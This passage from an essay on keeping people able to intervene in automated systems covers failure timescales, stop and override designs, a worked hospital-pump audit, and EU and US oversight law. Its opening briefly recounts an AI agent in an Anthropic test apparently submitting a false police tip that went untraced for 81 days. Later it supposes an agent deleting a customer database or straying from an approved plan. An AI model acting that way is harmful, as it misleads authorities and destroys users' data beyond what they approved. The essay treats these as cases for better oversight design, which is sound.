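Undoing the mistake depended almost entirely on how long it took someone to notice and report it. Once the police knew about it, they could discard the tip immediately. For 81 days, though, only Anthropic could trace the form to its test, and the police had no reason to ask. Amazon's practice of recording which agent acted, and on whose behalf, would help a company search its own logs, but the police can't see those logs. If the form had named the agent and the company running it, a detective could have called Anthropic the same day.

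## Designs that limit interference and keep a way to intervene

Before relying on a person to step in, a designer needs to know how quickly a failure will do harm. The false tip in Philadelphia did little harm in 81 days, so people could still correct it. The passengers on Qantas 72 hit the ceiling within two seconds, too soon for anyone to prevent it.

### Time, reversibility and a safe stop

In 1983, Bainbridge proposed choosing between manual shutdown and an automatic response based on how much time a failure allows. If an operator can safely spend several minutes working out what is happening, the operator can shut the plant down by hand. If a failure takes only a few seconds and gives no warning, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

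Between these extremes, an operator can "buy time" with a response practiced until it needs no thought. Operators need frequent sessions on a realistic simulator for this, and designers need to understand the possible failures well enough to be sure that the training covers every kind. If one person can't complete all the actions in time, the machine should do some of them. Bainbridge noted that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

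The rule is hard to apply to a failure nobody has imagined, because nobody knows how fast it will happen. Designers can partly solve this by estimating the most damage the machine could do per minute. Knight's engineers did not foresee that Power Peg would start running again, but they could have worked out how many orders their program was able to send. Designers can also slow the machine down. If a trading program can add at most $1 million a minute to its positions, and staff need ten minutes to find the fault and disconnect it, the unwanted position cannot exceed $10 million.

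Two further tests are whether someone can undo the action and whether stopping is safe. Shneiderman includes reversible actions among his design principles. An AI agent that moves files to a trash folder for 30 days instead of erasing them gives its user a month to restore them. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever that is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying.

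| Failure | Time before serious harm | Can someone undo it? | Is stopping safe? | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trading program buys shares by mistake | Seconds | Partly | Usually | Stop automatically, and let a person restart it |
| A welfare office sends a false debt notice | Weeks | Mostly, if it refunds the money | Yes | Have a person check the evidence first |
| An airliner loses its airspeed data | Seconds to minutes | No | No | Hold the aircraft steady and hand over gradually |
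| An AI agent deletes a customer database | Seconds | Only from a backup | Usually, but the job may be half done | Require approval to delete, and keep a backup |

### Shneiderman's two axes

Shneiderman, who plots automation and human control on separate axes, illustrates the four combinations with devices that give painkillers to hospital patients.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
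| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, within fixed limits | The patient squeezes a trigger, the pump works out a suitable dose, and a control center monitors hundreds of pumps |
| Low human control | A drip bag delivers a fixed amount | The pump chooses doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |

The fixed limits typically include a lockout of six to ten minutes after each dose and a cap on the total dose over one to four hours. Shneiderman prefers the design at the top right. The case for it is strong, because the patient knows how much pain they feel, which the sensors can't measure, and the pump can track how much drug is safe.

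He doesn't recommend the top right for everything. Airbags need high automation with little human control, and piano playing needs the reverse. He also warns against going too far in either direction. His example of excessive automation is MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software that pilots didn't know about. People with too much control can also make deadly mistakes, so he favors locks such as the one that keeps a self-cleaning oven shut while it is above 600 degrees Fahrenheit.

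The scheme works less well when a person's decision conflicts with a machine's in real time. If the pilot pulls the nose up while the computer pushes it down, the aircraft can follow only one of them. Bainbridge raised the same problem for an operator checking a computer that makes better decisions than people do: "which of the decisions is to be accepted?" Shneiderman's best examples mostly avoid this conflict. An elevator passenger chooses the floor and the machine controls the motor, so their decisions seldom conflict. But if a patient squeezes the pump's trigger during the lockout, the pump delivers nothing, and the patient has no control over the dose at that moment.

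I don't think this defeats the scheme, 

but it does limit what the scheme can settle. A device can offer plenty of automation and plenty of human control overall, yet its designer must still decide in advance who prevails in each conflict. Goedicke and colleagues make the same demand of anyone who designs controls that both people and machines can move. Shneiderman also has no way to measure how much control a person has, and lists such measures as a task for future research. Without them, it is easier to recognize excessive automation after a crash than before one.

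### Soft limits and automatic stops

A soft limit lets a person override the system, but only with effort. Goedicke and colleagues describe a button for connecting a generator to the power grid. The connection is safe only when the generator's alternating current is in step with the grid's, so the button is hard to press at first and gets easier as the two come into step. The resistance prevents a careless connection but allows a deliberate one, much as the sealed envelope on Vostok was meant to do.

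Soft limits fail when people get used to them. An operator who has to push hard past a limit every day, usually for good reason, will soon do so without thinking. Soft limits also do nothing to stop someone who intends harm. A designer can check whether operators are getting used to a limit by recording how often they push past it and how often they were right to.

An automatic stop is better than a manual one when there is no time to think. The circuit breakers on stock exchanges, for example, give people time to find mistakes and reconsider their orders. But a breaker meant to calm trading can also change how people trade. In January 2016, China introduced one that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent move in a leading share index and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent move. It closed the market twice in four days, and the regulator suspended it. Critics argued that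 traders had rushed to sell before the breaker could stop them from selling.

Automatic stops can also shut down healthy equipment, as Amazon's load balancers did. Designers can reduce this risk by limiting how much a stop can switch off at once and letting a person override it.

### A second person or a whole plan

Two-person authorization guards against one person's mistake or malice. The EU's AI Act will require it for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 14*, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before the organization using the system acts on it. The Act exempts police, migration, border control and asylum work where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, although these are some of the settings where a false match could do the most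 harm.

It matters that the two checkers work separately. Suppose each misses 20 percent of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 4 percent. If the second checker just agrees with the first, they will still miss 20 percent, and the organization pays a second person without catching any more errors. A second signature takes time, so it makes sense to require two people to start something dangerous but let either of them stop it.

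Bainbridge pointed out that a person can't check in real time whether a fast computer is following its rules, and can only judge at a higher level whether its decisions are acceptable. Reviewing a plan instead of each step lets a person make that judgment before the work begins, and there are far fewer plans than steps. The review can catch a misunderstanding about what the user wanted.

But the machine may depart from the plan, or a harmless-sounding phrase such as "remove old records" may cover more than the reviewer realizes. Bainbridge generally preferred to check the effects of an operator's actions rather than their order, because checking effects doesn't assume one particular method. Similarly, if an agent's plan involves deleting about 200 records, the system can halt at 250 and ask for approval again, whatever method the agent is using.

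### Controls that work when the system doesn't

Emergency access to a system should not depend on that system working, as Facebook's engineers found when they were locked out of their own network. Bainbridge passed on an early version of this advice for industrial plants, which was to wire the most important instruments directly and use computer displays for the finer detail, because operators who have grown used to computer displays may lose them in an emergency.

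A separate route can fail along with the main one if they share something nobody noticed, such as a power supply or a password server. It can also stop working without anyone finding out, because people rarely use it. Adding the route gives intruders another way in. The best test is a drill in which staff switch off the main route and try to get in without it.

Physical controls are useful for similar reasons. Goedicke and colleagues cite the destroyer USS John S. McCain, whose steering and throttle controls were in touchscreen menus. The crew lost track of what the controls were doing, and the ship collided with a tanker in 2017. Poor training also contributed. The safety-rating program Euro NCAP has since announced that, to earn its top rating, cars will need physical controls for certain functions.

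An emergency stop button won't work if it only sends a request to a program that has frozen, so it needs wiring that doesn't depend on that program. People can also press a button by accident, which is why some have covers.

Car doors with electric latches need a mechanical release for when the power fails. Passengers can use it to escape from a burning car only if they can find it in the dark and know how it works. Opening the door may also be dangerous, as it was for Lu Guanggu on the ring road in Wuhan. A passenger in that position also needs a way to move the car or stop the traffic.

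### Handing back control in stages

When the autopilot disconnected on Air France 447, the pilots had to fly the aircraft and work out what was wrong at the same time. In a staged hand-back, the automation would keep the aircraft level while the crew looked at the instruments, then transfer one task at a time as the pilots confirmed they were ready.

This guards against a confused first reaction. Bainbridge cites research showing that people take time to switch from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose the moment themselves. She also stresses that a person must know which tasks the computer is handling, or each may leave a task to the other.

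A gradual hand-back is safe only if the machine keeps working during it. If the machine has lost the data it needs, or is causing the trouble, a gradual transfer prolongs the danger. When MCAS wrongly pushed a plane's nose down, the pilots needed to disconnect it at once. Designers therefore need to provide a quick way to take over as well as a gradual one.

### Keeping one fault from reaching every unit

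A company can limit a common-cause failure by updating its machines in batches. Suppose it has 1,000 delivery robots and a faulty update makes each one stop within an hour. If the company updates ten robots first and waits a day, it has to collect only those ten instead of all 1,000.

Waiting a day between batches of updates doesn't help with a fault that takes years to appear, like the one in Knight's old code. Updating in batches also delays urgent security fixes and leaves different versions running side by side, as on Knight's eight servers. A company that does this needs to test the versions running together as well as separately.

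An operator can also limit the number of machines in use based on how many its staff could rescue at once, which might have eased the backlog in San Francisco.

### Seven things a person needs

Any of these designs can leave a person nominally in charge but unable to help. To intervene, a person needs notice that something is wrong, information about the cause, time to act, the skill to choose a remedy, the authority to use it, a control that works, and enough colleagues to handle everything that fails at once. Lacking one of these can make the others useless. The technicians at Knight, for example, had authority and working controls, but they spread the fault because they had poor information.

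The list can be used as a short audit. The hospital in the following example is invented, and so are all its numbers except the lockout and the dose cap, which fall within the ranges Shneiderman gives.

A ward has 30 patients on the automated pain pumps from the top right of Shneiderman's table, and three nurses work there at night. Each pump has an eight-minute lockout and a four-hour dose cap, and looks up the drug's strength in a hospital-wide list. One evening, an update gives the strength as a fifth of its true value, so every pump delivers five times the intended dose. The lockout still spaces out the doses, but the cap now allows five times as much drug. After four doses, a patient has received 20 milligrams, but the display shows 4 milligrams.

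An alarm sounds when a patient's breathing becomes dangerously slow, eight minutes before the harm becomes permanent. The nurse has to stop the pump and also give an antidote, because the drug is already in the patient's blood. The antidote is in a locked cabinet that requires two nurses to open.

| Need | Question for the hospital | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Who finds out, and how? | An alarm goes to the nurses' phones |
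| Information | Can they tell what is wrong? | The display is misleading, but the syringe label is right |
| Time | Will the remedy work soon enough? | No, by 30 seconds |
| Skill | Have they practiced it recently? | Two of the three nurses have |
| Authority | Can they act without permission? | They can stop the pump, but need a colleague to get the antidote |
| Working control | Does it work if the software fails? | Yes, the stop button cuts power to the motor |
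| Colleagues | How many patients can they treat at once? | Three at most |

The hospital could fix the time problem cheaply by putting the antidote in an unlocked box on the ward.

| Step | Locked cabinet | Box on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse notices the alarm | 0:30 | 0:30 |
| The nurse reaches the bed | 1:30 | 1:30 |
| The nurse recognizes an overdose and stops the pump | 1:00 | 1:00 |
| The nurse fetches and gives the antidote | 3:30 | 0:30 |
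| The antidote takes effect | 2:00 | 2:00 |
| Total (minutes and seconds) | 8:30 | 5:30 |

With one patient, that leaves two and a half minutes to spare. But the faulty list affects every pump, so suppose six alarms go off together. The nurses treat three patients and wait until 5:30 to see the antidote work. They now know the cause, but they need another minute and a half to reach the next three beds and 30 seconds to give the antidote. It takes effect two minutes later, at 9:30, which is a minute and a half too late.

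If the pumps stopped themselves and sounded the alarm five minutes sooner, the nurses would have 13 minutes and could save all six patients. Help for a third group of three would still come too late, at 13 minutes 30 seconds. The hospital should therefore try each new list on no more than six of the ward's pumps before updating the rest.

Stopping early is fairly safe here, because a patient whose pump stops for no reason will be in pain until a nurse restarts it but will probably suffer no lasting harm. But the earlier alarm may go off falsely more often. If it goes off 20 times a night for nothing, the nurses may start to respond more slowly and need more than the 30 seconds allowed for noticing it. The hospital would have to time real responses at night, not just drills that the staff expect.

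### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers several of the same needs. Its general duty applies to "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in employment, education, credit and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, monitor them, disregard or reverse their output, and halt them "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. The article also addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It requires oversight that suits the risks and the context, but sets no maximum response time and no minimum number of staff, except that two people must verify a biometric match.

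None of this applies yet. The main start date was to be 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit decisions
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, which National Law Review says include medical devices
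- 2 August 2030 for providers and public authorities to bring older high-risk systems intended for public authorities into line

Other high-risk systems in use before the relevant start date will be covered only if their design changes significantly. The 2028 date would probably apply to an AI-controlled pain pump. A robot in an unattended warehouse may fall under the EU's separate machinery regulation. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to that regulation by the same year.

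Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. European regulators have advised that the human involvement must be more than a token gesture, so a clerk who signs whatever the computer produces should not be enough.

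The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal had gone to two parliamentary committees, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

The American market access rule instead requires automatic checks before a trade if any electronic system helps to execute the order, because trading errors can grow too quickly for anyone to approve each order. Under the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), brokers must have controls that block certain orders before they reach the market. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that these include orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, orders with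 an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates.

Under this rule, the broker must still be able to monitor the controls directly and adjust them in real time, and normally nobody else may adjust them. Staff must get immediate reports of completed trades, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. This fits Bainbridge's rule fairly well, because people choose and review the limits that the machine applies within seconds.

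The original compliance date was 14 July 2011, according to Mondaq, though the SEC gave brokers longer for some requirements. Knight's accident happened more than a year later. Even when a rule requires a good design, somebody still has to check that the limit is connected to something that can block orders.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Green (2021), in a survey of oversight policies, argues that requiring oversight that people can't provide does harm. The requirement reassures the public, makes flawed algorithms easier to adopt, and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person who was supposed to catch the mistakes.

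Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and to provide evidence that any human oversight will work. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) agree that lawmakers often add a person to a system without considering whether the combination will work. In response, they propose regulating the person and machine together, including the displays, the training and the way control passes between them. Rules for railroads, nuclear reactors and medical devices already do some of this.

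They also point out that correcting errors is only one of nine roles a person might have. A person may also explain a decision, slow the process down, or treat someone facing a serious decision with dignity. Evidence that people are poor at spotting a machine's errors doesn't show that they are poor at these other roles. People do sometimes catch the errors, too. Green discusses child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of the mistaken risk scores from a faulty program.

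The two sides partly agree, since both want evidence about how the whole arrangement performs. Green's criticism is convincing against a law that merely requires a person to be present, but less so against one that requires an agency to measure how many errors its staff catch, how long they take and how many cases they can handle. Robodebt's officials could have met the first law by having someone sign each notice, but they would have struggled to meet the second.

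The remaining disagreement is about who should decide whether to use the system. Holding a public vote on every hospital pump would be impractical, and safety regulators are better placed to judge the pumps. Green's proposal makes more sense for a program that accuses thousands of people of owing money, because the people running it may be the least willing to admit that it is wrong.
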